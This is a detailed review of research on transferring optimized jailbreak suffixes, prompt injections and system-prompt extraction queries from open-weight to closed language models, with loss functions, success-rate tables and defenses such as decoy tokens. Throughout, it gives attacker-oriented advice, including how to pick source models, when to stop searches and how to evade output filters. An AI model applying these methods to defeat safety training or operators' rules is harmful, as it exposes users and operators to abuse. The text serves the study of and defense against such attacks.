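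The team also made strings on the preference-trained models and again found no consistent transfer. Strings from the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 did not reliably work on the 13-billion one, or the other way round. Much of this failure occurred because the strings had little effect even on the models they were made on. Strings made on the larger Llama-2 raised that model's rate of harmful replies by an average of only 4 points. When the team searched on both sizes together, two of the three strings got no harmful reply from either. Each search ran for up to 24 hours, which the researchers say is more computing than an average attacker could afford.

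These findings are consistent with the 2023 measurements. When Meade and colleagues used the original requests and the phrase-based check, they got similar results on the four open models they compared. They also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, but saw little effect on GPT-4.

They put the closed models in an appendix and gave two reasons for drawing no firm conclusions from them. A company may have patched its model against these attacks without telling anyone. Outsiders also don't know what surrounds the model, such as input and output filters or a hidden system prompt, so when a string fails, they can't tell whether the model resisted it or never received it.

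Meade and colleagues' claim is narrower than their title. They say that most GCG runs fail to produce a string that transfers well, and that strings from a given source fail on most other models, but they don't say that transferable strings don't exist. Zou and colleagues could still be right that some strings break GPT-3.5, even if an attacker cannot count on finding one for the next model, as Meade and colleagues argue.

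Huang and colleagues later found much the same pattern with plain GCG. They made 50 strings on each of five open models and picked the best string for each target. The best strings worked on 50% to 92% of requests to GPT-3.5, depending on the open model they came from, but on at most 2% of requests to GPT-4 and 6% of requests to GPT-4o.

### Searching for strings that switch off refusal

Huang and colleagues had optimized each of these strings for a single request on a single model, but a few of them worked on nearly every request, contrary to the usual view that strings made this way should work nowhere else. On Llama-2, the strings succeeded on 34% of the requests they were made for, while the best one succeeded on 88% of all 50 requests. The team guessed that the few widely effective strings disabled the model's tendency to refuse, whereas the others only pushed it toward particular words.

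They built this idea into a new objective called IRIS. It relies on a discovery about the inside of language models. If researchers record a model's internal activations while it reads harmful requests, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract one average from the other, they get a "refusal direction". The further a prompt pushes the activations along this direction, the more likely the model is to refuse. IRIS adds a penalty for that to the usual loss:

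L(*x*) = −(1 − β) log *p*(*y* | *x*) + β Σ (*r* · *h*)²

As in GCG's loss, *x* is the prompt and *y* the wanted reply. The refusal direction is *r*, and the sum runs over the activations *h* that the model computes at the last token of the prompt. β sets the balance between the two parts. For *y*, the team used whatever the source model replied after they edited the refusal direction out of its activations, rather than a standard opening. An attacker needs the weights for all of this.

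The source model was Llama-3-8B. The next table gives the success rate of a single string on 50 new requests. AutoDAN is an evolutionary search that starts from a human-written jailbreak.

| Search method | Starting text | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Arbitrary | 20% | 0% | 2% |
| GCG with IRIS | Arbitrary | 86% | 30% | 22% |
| AutoDAN | Handwritten | 72% | 14% | 56% |
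| AutoDAN with IRIS | Handwritten | 90% | 52% | 76% |

The new objective improved results in every column, but the paper's best-known result, 76% on GPT-4o, is due in large part to the handwritten start. AutoDAN reached 56% without IRIS, while IRIS reached only 22% without a handwritten start. An earlier version of the work, *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, reported the same 22% on GPT-4o for IRIS added to GCG. The 76% comes from a different kind of search, so the difference between the two versions of the paper doesn't show that attacks on GPT-4o more than tripled in strength. Huang and colleagues describe the stronger version of the attack as only partly automatic.

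The success rate here also depends on how attempts are counted. The team made 50 strings, chose the one that did best on the original requests, and sent it once with each new request. It is unclear from the paper's formula which model's replies they used to choose it, but they say that the attacker queries the target only once per request, which suggests that they used other models. With AutoDAN and IRIS, the success rate on GPT-4o was 54% when they used each string only on the request it was made for, 76% for the best string, and 86% when a request counted as a success if any of the 50 strings worked. The 76% represents 38 of 50 requests, so chance alone leaves a range of roughly 63% to 86%.

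The same strings worked on models that reason before answering. The best string succeeded on 48% of requests to o1-preview and 66% of requests to o3-mini, and at least one string succeeded on 82% and 78%, respectively. OpenAI's filter rejected 1,023 of the 2,500 attempts on o1-mini before the model could answer, and the model itself refused another 939. Both are failed attacks to a customer, but another operator might use a model without such a filter.

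IRIS is designed to produce transferable suffixes, which earlier searches found by luck. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language* (2025) also connects transfer to the refusal direction, and finds that transfer depends partly on the request.

### Asking for the opening instead of forcing it

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also changed the objective, but in a simpler way. In *Guiding not Forcing*, they argue that the usual loss is needlessly demanding, because the string must both overcome the model's refusal and make the model use an exact opening that the prompt doesn't call for. Models tend to begin their responses differently, as Zhu and colleagues had found, and even format them differently. A string optimized to force an unnatural phrase from one model is therefore fitted to that model alone.

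To remedy this, they add an ordinary sentence to the prompt telling the model how to begin its response, so the string only has to make the model follow that instruction. They also compute the loss on just the first few words of the opening, so a model can vary the rest without penalty. They call this a "guiding" loss, in contrast to GCG's "forcing" loss. The table shows success rates for strings made on Llama-3-8B.

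| Target model | Forcing loss | Guiding loss |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.2% | 21.0% |
| Gemma-7B | 0.3% | 10.7% |
| Qwen2-7B | 31.5% | 87.5% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 24.0% | 58.8% |
| Vicuna-7B | 17.8% | 88.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.8% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4 | 5.8% | 13.5% |
| Mean of the seven | 18.4% | 50.3% |

The rise from 18.4% to 50.3% comes mostly from the open models, which make up five of the seven targets. Qwen2 and Vicuna account for more than half of it. For the two closed models alone, the mean success rate rises from 26.3% to 42.9%, and the attack still fails on GPT-4 more than six times out of seven. Some of the gain also comes from a better search on the source model, Llama-3, where the success rate rose from 31.5% to 85.2%. A string that fails on the model it was optimized against is unlikely to work on others.

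Yang and colleagues used a stricter count than Huang and colleagues. Each of their runs produced one string for all 200 requests, and they averaged three runs rather than picking the best. This may partly explain why their rates on GPT-4 look so much lower. On the same benchmark, with the same judge, the best IRIS string scored 26% on GPT-4, compared with 13.5% for the guiding loss, though the versions of GPT-4 may have differed.

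The team also tested the two changes separately. Shortening the loss without adding the sentence lowered the mean to 14.1%. Adding the sentence without shortening the loss raised it to 44.8%, so the sentence accounts for most of the improvement. The main comparison doesn't include the sentence without an optimized string, so it doesn't show how well the sentence works alone. In 2023, a similar instruction scored 13.1% on an earlier GPT-4, almost the same as the guiding loss scored on a later one, although the requests and the judge were different.

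The choice of requests made an even larger difference. Yang and colleagues tested the same strings on two other collections of harmful requests, without searching again. On GPT-3.5, the guiding strings succeeded on 85.2% of one collection and 10.9% of the other. On GPT-4, the rates were 59.4% and 15.4%. Yang and colleagues did not subtract the rate at which the models answered without an attack, so the 85.2% may include many requests that GPT-3.5 would have answered anyway.

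### An old string or a new search

Zou and colleagues told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about their results before publishing them, and expected the examples in the paper to stop working. Copying one of those strings into a chatbot today therefore mainly tests whether the company has dealt with that string.

To test the method, a researcher has to run the search again and try the new strings. Meade and colleagues did this, and their new strings still worked on GPT-3.5 the year after OpenAI learned of the attack. If they had reused only the published strings and seen them fail, they might have concluded that OpenAI had fixed the problem.

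The result of a new search depends partly on luck, however. Researchers usually publish their best string, so a repeat run will often produce a worse one. In 2023, a string made on Llama-2 worked on 84% of new requests to the same model. Meade and colleagues repeated the method three times and got a best result of 59.7% and a mean of 38.0%, with a standard deviation of almost 20 points. Yang and colleagues saw similar variation in transfer to GPT-3.5, where three runs with the forcing loss had a mean of 46.8% and a standard deviation of 17.9 points. A single new string, whether it succeeds or fails, is therefore weak evidence of how well other strings made by the same method will work.

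Reusing strings makes closed models easier to compare because the attack stays the same. Huang and colleagues used one set of strings from Llama-3 on every closed model they tested, so differences between those models cannot come from luck in the search. The test still favors models that happen to resist strings from Llama-3.

A new search also needs a source model it can break. Even with the weights of GPT-OSS-20B, Tan and colleagues succeeded on only 4.0% of ordinary harmful requests and 12.3% of requests for harmful code. They kept their searches short to save computing time, so a longer search might do better. An attacker can also choose an older or less well-defended source model. In the plain GCG tests by Huang and colleagues, the strings that did best on GPT-3.5 came from the first version of Mistral-7B, which was much easier to break than Llama-3. The best Mistral-7B string worked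 on 92% of requests to GPT-3.5 but on none to GPT-4.

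## Why some strings transfer and others do not

Researchers first studied transfer in image classifiers, programs that label what a picture shows. A change too small for people to notice can make a classifier mislabel a picture, and the altered picture often fools other classifiers too. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues review several explanations from that field in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that different classifiers learn similar "non-robust features", patterns that help predict the right label but that a tiny change can add or remove. For instance, photographs of cats might share a faint texture that photographs of dogs lack. Two classifiers trained on similar photographs would both rely on that texture, so an attacker could fool both by adding it to a picture of a dog.

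Demontis and colleagues, also in 2019, pointed to other factors, including how similar the models' gradients are. Suppose an attacker changes an input by a small step of length *d*, in the direction that lowers the loss fastest on model 1. The loss on model 2 then changes by roughly

Δ*L*₂ ≈ −*d* · |*g*₂| · cos θ

where *g*₂ is model 2's gradient and θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. If the gradients point the same way, cos θ is 1 and the step works as well as one designed for model 2. If they are at right angles, cos θ is 0 and the step does nothing.

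Neither explanation fully applies to text, where a gradient only roughly predicts the effect of replacing a token. People can also see an adversarial suffix and sometimes read part of it. Zou and colleagues noticed that one of their strings contained a recognizable instruction close to what they had been searching for. They also had the impression that searching over several requests and models produced such wording more often. A string like that could transfer because the other model responds to its meaning, even if the two models share no hidden flaw.

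### The refusal direction

Much of the recent work on language models starts from the refusal direction, which the IRIS attack of Huang and colleagues penalizes. It is the difference between two averages of a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token:

*v* = mean(*a* for harmful requests) − mean(*a* for harmless requests)

Here *a* stands for the activations at a request's last token. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues showed that subtracting the refusal direction, *v*, from the activations made models refuse fewer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Researchers can compute *v* at any layer and usually choose the one where it changes the model's behavior most.

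Ball and colleagues used the refusal direction to define three quantities that might predict whether a suffix works. In the table, *a* stands for the activations after the request alone, *a*′ for the activations after the request and suffix, and *p*(*a*) for the part of *a* along *v*.

| Quantity | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | *a* · *v* | How strongly the request alone points toward refusal |
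| Suffix push | *a* · *v* − *a*′ · *v* | How much the suffix reduces this |
| Orthogonal shift | ‖(*a*′ − *p*(*a*′)) − (*a* − *p*(*a*))‖ | How far the suffix moves the activations in all other directions |

Real activations have thousands of coordinates, but this example uses two. Let the refusal direction be (1, 0), and suppose a request produces the activations (10, 2). The request's refusal connectivity is 10. If a suffix moves the activations to (4, 5), the suffix push is 6 and the orthogonal shift is 3.

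### Ten thousand suffixes per model

Ball and colleagues tested jailbreaks on four small open models: Qwen-2.5-3B, Vicuna-13B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.2-1B. For each model, they ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 harmful requests, producing 10,000 suffixes. They then tried every suffix on the 99 requests it was not made for, a total of 990,000 tests per model. A language model classified the replies, and its labels matched a human's on 98.65% of a sample of 2,000.

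Most of this work concerns transfer from one request to another on the same model. Some requests got past the model's refusals with almost any suffix, and some suffixes worked on many requests. A suffix sometimes failed on the request it was optimized for but worked on others.

The team fitted a logistic regression to estimate how each of the three quantities changes the odds of success while the other two stay fixed. They allowed for differences between individual requests and suffixes, and rescaled each quantity so that one unit equals one standard deviation. A positive number in the next table means that transfer succeeds more often when that quantity is higher.

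| | Qwen-2.5-3B | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Variation explained | 69% | 50% | 59% | 19% |

Suffix push was the best predictor on every model except Vicuna, where the request itself mattered more. The coefficients are on a logarithmic scale, so their practical effect depends on how easy the model is to break. On Qwen, they imply that a typical suffix has about a 3% chance of working on a typical request, and a suffix with a push one standard deviation above average has about a 39% chance. On Llama-3.2, the same increase raises the chance from about 0.1% to 0.4%.

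The orthogonal shift is harder to interpret. When the team tested it alone, a larger shift was associated with more success on all four models. When they also included the suffix push, the relationship turned negative on two of the models. Powerful suffixes probably move the activations a long way in every direction, and most of the benefit comes from the movement away from refusal.

Similarity in meaning between two requests explained less than 5% of the variation in transfer on every model. A suffix made for a question about explosives is only slightly more likely to work on another question about weapons than on one about fraud.

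Ball and colleagues then tried to change the success rate by changing these quantities. First they had Vicuna reword each request ten ways. Attacks succeeded more often on the versions that pointed less toward refusal, but the correlation was only −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama-3.2.

Next they changed GCG's loss to reward suffixes for a larger push. On Llama-3.2, the best of six settings raised the success rate from 1.4% to 2.1% (from 552 to 855 successes in 40,000 tests). When they rewarded the orthogonal shift instead, the rate rose from 1.5% to 2.7%, but they tested only 2,000 cases. In both experiments, too large a reward made the attack worse than ordinary GCG. Since they picked the best setting after seeing the results, the true gains may be somewhat smaller.

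### From small open models to closed ones

Ball and colleagues measured the push at the end of the prompt, just before the model starts its reply, so a large push partly means that the model is already about to comply. Their measurements identify the internal change that goes with success, but the experiments don't explain why a suffix found on an open model would cause the same change in a different one.

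They tested transfer between only one pair of models. When they moved suffixes from Llama-3.2 to Qwen, a larger push and a lower refusal connectivity again predicted success, and the quantities explained 35% of the variation. In the other direction, so few suffixes worked that none of the effects was statistically significant.

Only a closed model's developer can repeat the analysis on it, because the analysis requires the model's activations. The four models are also much smaller than commercial models. A closed model may have had much more safety training, may reason before answering, and may be protected by filters.

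IRIS provides better evidence about closed models, because adding it to GCG raised the success rate on GPT-4 from 0% to 30%. Huang and colleagues also changed the target output used in the search, so the refusal direction may not account for the whole increase. Still, the increase would be hard to explain if GPT-4 represented harmful requests completely differently from Llama-3, the source model.

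The explanation may not extend to an operator's rules, such as a rule against giving discounts. This is because researchers find the refusal direction by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, and a request for a discount is harmless.

### Suffixes that capture attention

Other research explains universal suffixes through attention, the mechanism a language model uses at each layer to update a token's activations with information from earlier tokens, giving some more weight than others. The last tokens of the prompt are special markers that show where the reply begins. They carry no information about the request, so the model has to draw it from the text before them.

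In a GCG attack, the suffix supplies an unusually large share of what reaches these markers and crowds out the harmful request. The suffixes that supply the largest share also work on the most requests. Changing the search to favor a larger share made suffixes up to five times as universal in some cases, without extra computation. Suppressing the effect inside the model cut the attack's success by at least half, with little loss of ordinary usefulness. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the mechanism and saw the success rate change.

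The two accounts are compatible because a suffix can act through attention to shift the activations at the end of the prompt away from the refusal direction. If the final positions attend more to the suffix and less to the request, their activations contain less information about the harm and should point less toward refusal. A researcher could test this by weakening attention to the suffix and measuring whether the shift shrinks.

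The two explanations give different predictions for a suffix that dominates the final tokens without reducing refusal, which should fail if the refusal direction is what matters. They may also differ for operators' rules. A suffix that crowds out a harmful request might also crowd out a line in the system prompt, even one unrelated to harm. However, the attention findings concern harmful requests, and they explain why a suffix works on many requests to one model, not why it works on many models.

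### Models that learned from other models

When Zou and colleagues published the first strings that worked on ChatGPT, they suspected that using Vicuna as a source model had helped. Vicuna's makers had trained it on ChatGPT's replies, so it is in some sense a distilled copy of ChatGPT, meaning a model trained to imitate it. Attacks on image classifiers transfer unusually well between a model and its distilled copy. This could explain why Vicuna strings worked much better on GPT-3.5 than on Claude 2.

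Zou and colleagues proposed testing the idea by distilling other commercial models, and their paper includes a partial test. Strings made on versions of LLaMA fine-tuned on Claude's outputs had a higher average success rate on closed models than strings from their other sources. If lineage were the cause, the gain should be largest on Claude, but the average combines several closed models, so it cannot show whether this happened. The Claude-tuned models may have been good sources for some other reason.

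Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested the idea more directly in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, though only on open models. They first measured how similarly 20 models represent harmless text. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they used each model's activations to find the 100 closest prompts. The similarity score for two models is the number of prompt-neighbor pairs found in both, divided by the number found in either. If two models agree on 59 of the 100 neighbors of every prompt, the score is 59/141, or about 0.42.

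They then tried 33 jailbreak methods on 313 harmful requests. The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No pair of highly similar models showed weak transfer by this measure. Transfer between dissimilar models varied and was sometimes strong, so similarity seems to be enough for transfer but not necessary.

Angell and colleagues then made models more similar on purpose. They trained an open "student" model on a "teacher" model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, mixed with the student's own refusals of harmful ones. They never gave the teacher a harmful request. With Gemma-2-27B as the teacher and Qwen-2.5-14B as the student, the similarity score rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three teacher-student pairs, GCG strings made on the trained student worked better on the teacher than strings made on the original student.

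The gain supports the lineage explanation because the student became a better stand-in for the teacher without learning anything from it about harmful requests. But Angell and colleagues compared each student with its own earlier version, so some of the gain may have come from the extra training rather than from imitating that particular teacher.

However, strings do not always transfer between models that share a base model. Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat do, yet *AmpleGCG* (2024) reports that strings made on Vicuna transfer poorly to Llama-2-Chat. The paper suggests that the difference comes from their later training. Vicuna received light imitation training, whereas Meta put its chat model through repeated adversarial testing and reinforcement learning. This agrees with Meade and colleagues' finding that models with preference training are much harder to break.

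Some closed products are fine-tuned versions of open models, so an attacker often has access to a model more closely related to the target than Vicuna was to ChatGPT. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Yu and Sakuma (2025) cite Replit and Phind as coding companies that have publicly said they fine-tune open models. The researchers fine-tuned four open chat models on five ordinary datasets, such as general instructions, mathematics problems and programming tasks. They then ran GCG on each original model and tested the resulting jailbreaks on its fine-tuned copies. For comparison, they also ran GCG directly on the copies.

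| Original model | GCG run on the fine-tuned copies | GCG run on the original, tried on the copies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 47.4% | 24.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.8% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 50.4% | 22.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 36.0% | 12.6% |

An attacker with only the original model succeeded about a third to a half as often as one with the copy's weights. The transfer figures slightly understate the attacker's success, because Tan, Yu and Sakuma counted a string only if it worked on both the original and the copy.

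Strings transferred much better when they were made on the target's exact ancestor. Tan, Yu and Sakuma also designed a search for this setting, and the strings it made on Llama-2-7B worked on 54% to 69% of requests to that model's fine-tuned copies. When they used a different source model, the strings worked on at most 4% of requests, even when the source was the larger Llama-2-13B.

Hidden instructions and images show the same gap. Hofer and colleagues tested GCG injections made on Qwen3-4B, unchanged, on other models. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) tested slightly altered images that mislead agents browsing the web. The next table compares these results with those of Tan, Yu and Sakuma.

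| Attack | Closely related target | Unrelated target |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak strings from Llama-2-7B, or from other models (Tan, Yu and Sakuma) | 54–69% | 0–4% |
| GCG injections from Qwen3-4B (Hofer and colleagues) | 25–36% on Qwen3-32B | Under 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5; 2–8% on Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Altered images (*Adversarial Images*) | 81–94% | 4.5–24% |

Hofer and colleagues used only tasks where the search had worked at least once on Qwen3-4B, so even their low figures are higher than an attacker would get on tasks chosen at random. In the image experiments, the altered images still made the attacker's command more probable on unrelated models, but usually not by enough for the agent to carry it out. An attack can therefore have some effect on a closed model and still count as a complete failure.

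### When the search runs too long

A lower loss on the source model does not always mean better transfer. Zou and colleagues optimized a suffix on four Vicuna and Guanaco models and tested it on closed models at different stages of the run. In the first half of the run, the loss fell sharply and the success rate on closed models rose. In the second half, the loss leveled off and the success rate began to fall.

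They interpret this as overfitting. Early in a search, the program finds changes that would make many models more likely to comply. Once it runs out of these, it can lower the loss further only by exploiting details specific to the source models, and some of those changes make the string less effective on other models.

The evidence comes from one run, but other results suggest the same thing. In tests by Hofer and colleagues, GCG injections made for a single task worked 61.3% of the time on Qwen3-4B, compared with 47.5% for injections made for several tasks at once. But on the related Qwen3-32B, the single-task injections worked 24.7% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the multi-task injections. The injections that fit the source model less closely transferred better. Yang and colleagues' guiding loss, which constrains the string less than ordinary GCG does, also improved transfer.

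This does not necessarily conflict with Angell and colleagues' finding that stronger jailbreaks transfer better. They measured strength by having a judge score ten replies from the source model for how harmful and useful they were, and a lower loss does not guarantee higher scores.

An attacker cannot tell from the loss alone when to stop. They could keep one open model out of the search and stop when the strings no longer become more effective against it, which requires no queries to the target.

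### A nearly identical copy

Similarity between models is not the only thing that determines whether a string transfers. In *TrapSuffix*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that strings worked much less well on slightly modified copies of three open models than on the originals. They made the copies by fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The additions took up about 16 megabytes on average, while the models have 7 to 13 billion parameters. On a standard test of general knowledge, the modified Qwen and Llama models scored within two points of the originals.

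Jailbreak suffixes that worked on 38% to 89% of requests to the original models worked on none of the requests to the copies. Each original model and its copy would probably still count as very similar by Angell and colleagues' measure, which uses only harmless prompts.

Du and colleagues, however, trained these copies as a defense against this kind of search. They used a set of decoy tokens and trained the model so that suffixes containing them appear promising during the search but lead to harmless replies. A search on the defended model tends to get stuck on these suffixes, and if it does succeed, the decoys can help the defender recognize the resulting suffix. The result shows that a small change can block transfer when it is designed to do so. The ordinary fine-tunes of Tan, Yu and Sakuma, which kept part of the vulnerability, are a better guide to what happens without such a defense.

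*Antares-Smaug* (2026) reports that injection attacks transferred between some versions of a single model, Laya, but not others. The attacks that did best on the released version also tended to do best on a fine-tuned copy, with a rank correlation of 0.95 across 45 test conditions. The average success rate of text injections was 55.8% on the released version, 31.2% on the copy, and 2.7% on a version whose training data also included injections.

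General safety training seems to be less effective than training aimed at the attack. Tan, Yu and Sakuma added up to 2,000 examples of safe behavior when they fine-tuned Llama-2, but their specialized attack still worked more than 42% of the time, down from nearly 60%.

An attack string transfers between two models only if they respond to it in similar ways. Similarity on ordinary text is usually a good sign of this, but two models can respond almost identically to ordinary text and very differently to an optimized string, because ordinary text rarely leads a model into the states that the string exploits. A developer can also change how a model responds to attacks without much affecting how it responds to harmless text.

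Du and colleagues also found that a string can fail on its source model and work elsewhere. Suffixes optimized on the defended Qwen model failed on that model but worked on 51% of requests to an unrelated open model, Yi-1.5-9B, compared with 25% for suffixes from the undefended Qwen. This is one result among many, and the defense lowered transfer to several other models. Still, the result means that protecting one open model does not necessarily protect the rest.

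### Strong sources and weak targets

Transfer also depends on whether the source or the target model is harder to break. In Ball and colleagues' experiments, suffixes made on Llama-3.2 worked better on the less robust Qwen than suffixes made on Qwen did on Llama-3.2. Two large studies of indirect prompt injection found the same asymmetry among commercial models, but they used attacks written by people rather than optimized strings.

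*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combines 18 everyday tasks with 35 injection templates to make 630 tests. Each test places an injection in a copy of a site such as Gmail or Amazon, and the attack succeeds if the agent clicks the attacker's button or link. One set of templates is labeled "adversarial suffixes", but it uses fixed text and no search. Every model faced the same 630 tests. The table shows how many injections worked on each model and how often those same injections also worked on others.

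| Source model | Success rate on this model | Average success on the other five | Success on GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13% | 82.5% | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17% | 70.4% | 56.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 20% | 68.9% | 56.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 27% | 55.0% | 38.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 51.1% | 32.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43% | 39.1% | 26.0% |

The fewer injections worked on a model, the better the successful ones transferred. Korgul and colleagues conclude that an attacker should develop attacks on the most robust agent and expect them to work on weaker ones.

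Much of this pattern is arithmetic, though. Of the injections tested, 80 worked on GPT-5, 273 worked on DeepSeek-R1, and about 71 worked on both. That is 89% of GPT-5's total but only 26% of DeepSeek-R1's. Even if all 80 of GPT-5's injections had also worked on DeepSeek-R1, the transfer rate from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-5 would have been only 29%. When models are given the same tests, the rates in the two directions differ whenever one model is easier to break than the other.

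GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 failed on the same injections more often than chance would predict. If the two models had failed independently, 43% of the injections that worked on GPT-5 would have worked on DeepSeek-R1, and 13% of those that worked on DeepSeek-R1 would have worked on GPT-5. Both actual rates are about twice as high. But some of this overlap may come from the tests rather than the wording of the attacks. For example, buttons worked far better than links and accounted for 77 of the 80 successes against GPT-5.

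A low attack success rate does not always mean a model is robust. Llama 4 Maverick completed only 22% of its tasks when not under attack, so it may have avoided some injections by failing to use the website properly. Its injections still transferred better than those of Claude Sonnet 3.7, which completed 83% of its tasks.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a public contest that Gray Swan AI ran after its 2025 agent competition. In a trial round and the main rounds, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models in 41 scenarios involving tools, programming or a computer screen. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final message. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates ranging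 from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Dziemian and colleagues then selected 2,679 successful attacks, up to nine for each combination of model and scenario, and replayed them on all the models. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had broken GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 worked more than 10% of the time on every other model except Opus 4.5, where the rate was 1% to 5%. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model, worked 25% to 64% of the time on the more vulnerable models, 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and never on Opus 4.5.

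Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit more basic weaknesses in how models follow instructions. Selection could produce the same pattern, because any attack that gets past the hardest model is likely to be a good one, for whatever reason, and will probably work on easier models too. Dziemian and colleagues also point out that participants could take an attack that worked on one model and adapt it for another. An attack recorded against Opus 4.5 may have begun as an attack on a weaker model, in which case it had already transferred by the time it was recorded.

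The organizers published 95 successful attacks on Qwen that did not work on any closed model. They chose these attacks for release because they had failed to transfer, so the set does not show that the transfer rate is zero. Seeing these attacks fail again on a closed model reveals almost nothing about other attacks on Qwen. The replayed attacks are better evidence, and their success depended heavily on the closed model. Some closed models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier, were among the easiest to break.

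These handwritten attacks are still relevant to optimized strings. No search fitted them to a particular model, so they avoid the overfitting that affects GCG. In TRAP, between 26% and 78% of the injections that worked on an open model also worked on a given closed one. Hofer and colleagues' GCG injections from Qwen3-4B worked less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but an optimized string will probably do worse than a readable attack on a stronger target because it is also overfitted to its source model. Even readable attacks on Qwen never worked on Opus 4.5, so gibberish is not the only reason that attacks from open models fail.

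Du and colleagues give some direct evidence on source strength for optimized strings. They used a search designed for transfer to make jailbreak suffixes on three undefended open models, then tested the suffixes on four other open models and three closed ones (Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1 mini).

| Source model | Success on the source | Average on four open models | Average on three closed models |
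|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 89% | 10.0% | 10.3% |
| Vicuna-13B | 81% | 16.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 38% | 20.8% | 15.0% |

The model that was hardest to break produced the strings that transferred best. Vicuna's strings transferred worst to the closed models, working on only 2% of requests to GPT-3.5, compared with 14% for Llama-3's. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's replies, so one would expect its strings to transfer better than the others. But OpenAI had known about Vicuna strings since 2023 and may have trained later versions of GPT-3.5 to resist them.

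Three source models are too few to establish a rule, and Meade and colleagues found that strings optimized on a robust model may barely work even on that model. An attacker targeting a closed model should therefore prefer the most robust open model that their search algorithm can still break, and a better algorithm lets them use a more robust one.

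## What transfers against an operator's rules

Few studies come close to testing whether a string optimized on an open-weight model can make an assistant built on a closed model break its operator's rules, such as those a furniture shop sets for its assistant. Most of these studies cover only the rule against revealing the system prompt.

### Stealing system prompts with a stand-in model

Many operators regard their system prompt as a trade secret. The website Poe hosts applications built on several companies' models, and Hui, Yuan and colleagues report in *PLEAK* (2024) that 55% of the 7,165 applications they checked there kept the system prompt hidden. The team wanted a query that would make such an application repeat its prompt. They had no access to the weights behind the applications, so they built stand-ins from an open model and a small collection of system prompts, then searched for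 a query that worked on all the stand-ins.

The loss resembles GCG's:

L(*q*) = −Σ (1/*n*) log *p*(*s* | *s*, *q*)

Here *q* is the query, *s* is one of the stand-in system prompts, *n* is the length of *s* in tokens, and the sum runs over all the prompts. The loss is low if the model, given the system prompt and the query, is likely to reply with the system prompt. GCG targets a short opening, whereas this search targets the whole system prompt, which is much harder to reach all at once. Hui and colleagues therefore started with the first few tokens of each prompt and lengthened the target in steps.

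The attack also uses two techniques that don't depend on the search. The attacker sends several queries and keeps the longest passage that two of the replies share. The queries also get the application to alter the text slightly, so that a filter looking for the exact prompt will miss it. The attacker then undoes the alteration.

The team optimized four queries on Llama-2 and tried them on 50 Poe applications. They also adapted GCG and AutoDAN to the same goal, again using Llama-2, and collected handwritten queries from two earlier papers.

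| Attack | Full prompt recovered, extra text allowed | Exact prompt recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten queries, first paper | 16% | 2% |
| Handwritten queries, second paper | 24% | 20% |
| Adapted GCG | 10% | 8% |
| Adapted AutoDAN | 26% | 18% |
| PLeak, one query | 60% | 42% |
| PLeak, four queries | 72% | 68% |

The 68% is 34 of 50 applications, so chance alone leaves a range of roughly 54% to 79%. Even the low end is far above the other methods' rates. But the figure is not a transfer rate from open to closed models, because Hui and colleagues did not know which model each application used. Poe offered Llama 2 as well as ChatGPT and Google's PaLM 2, so some of the applications may have run on a model from the source model's own family.

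The optimized wording may also explain less of PLeak's advantage than the table suggests. Hui and colleagues report that altering the text raised the share of full prompts recovered by around 0.50. If they mean 50 percentage points, PLeak without this step would have done about as well as the handwritten queries, which did not use it.

Hui and colleagues chose applications with public system prompts so they could check the recovered text. Those operators had not tried to hide their prompts, so most of the leaks probably broke no rule. The team also tested an application of their own and found that hiding the prompt made no difference. In a separate test on simulated applications, they added an instruction to ignore extraction attempts, and the queries still recovered 91% of the prompts. Putting the system prompt in quotation marks worked better, reducing recovery to 49%. When they added a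 filter that deleted any sentence of the system prompt from the replies, PLeak recovered 30% of the Poe prompts exactly, and the other methods recovered none.

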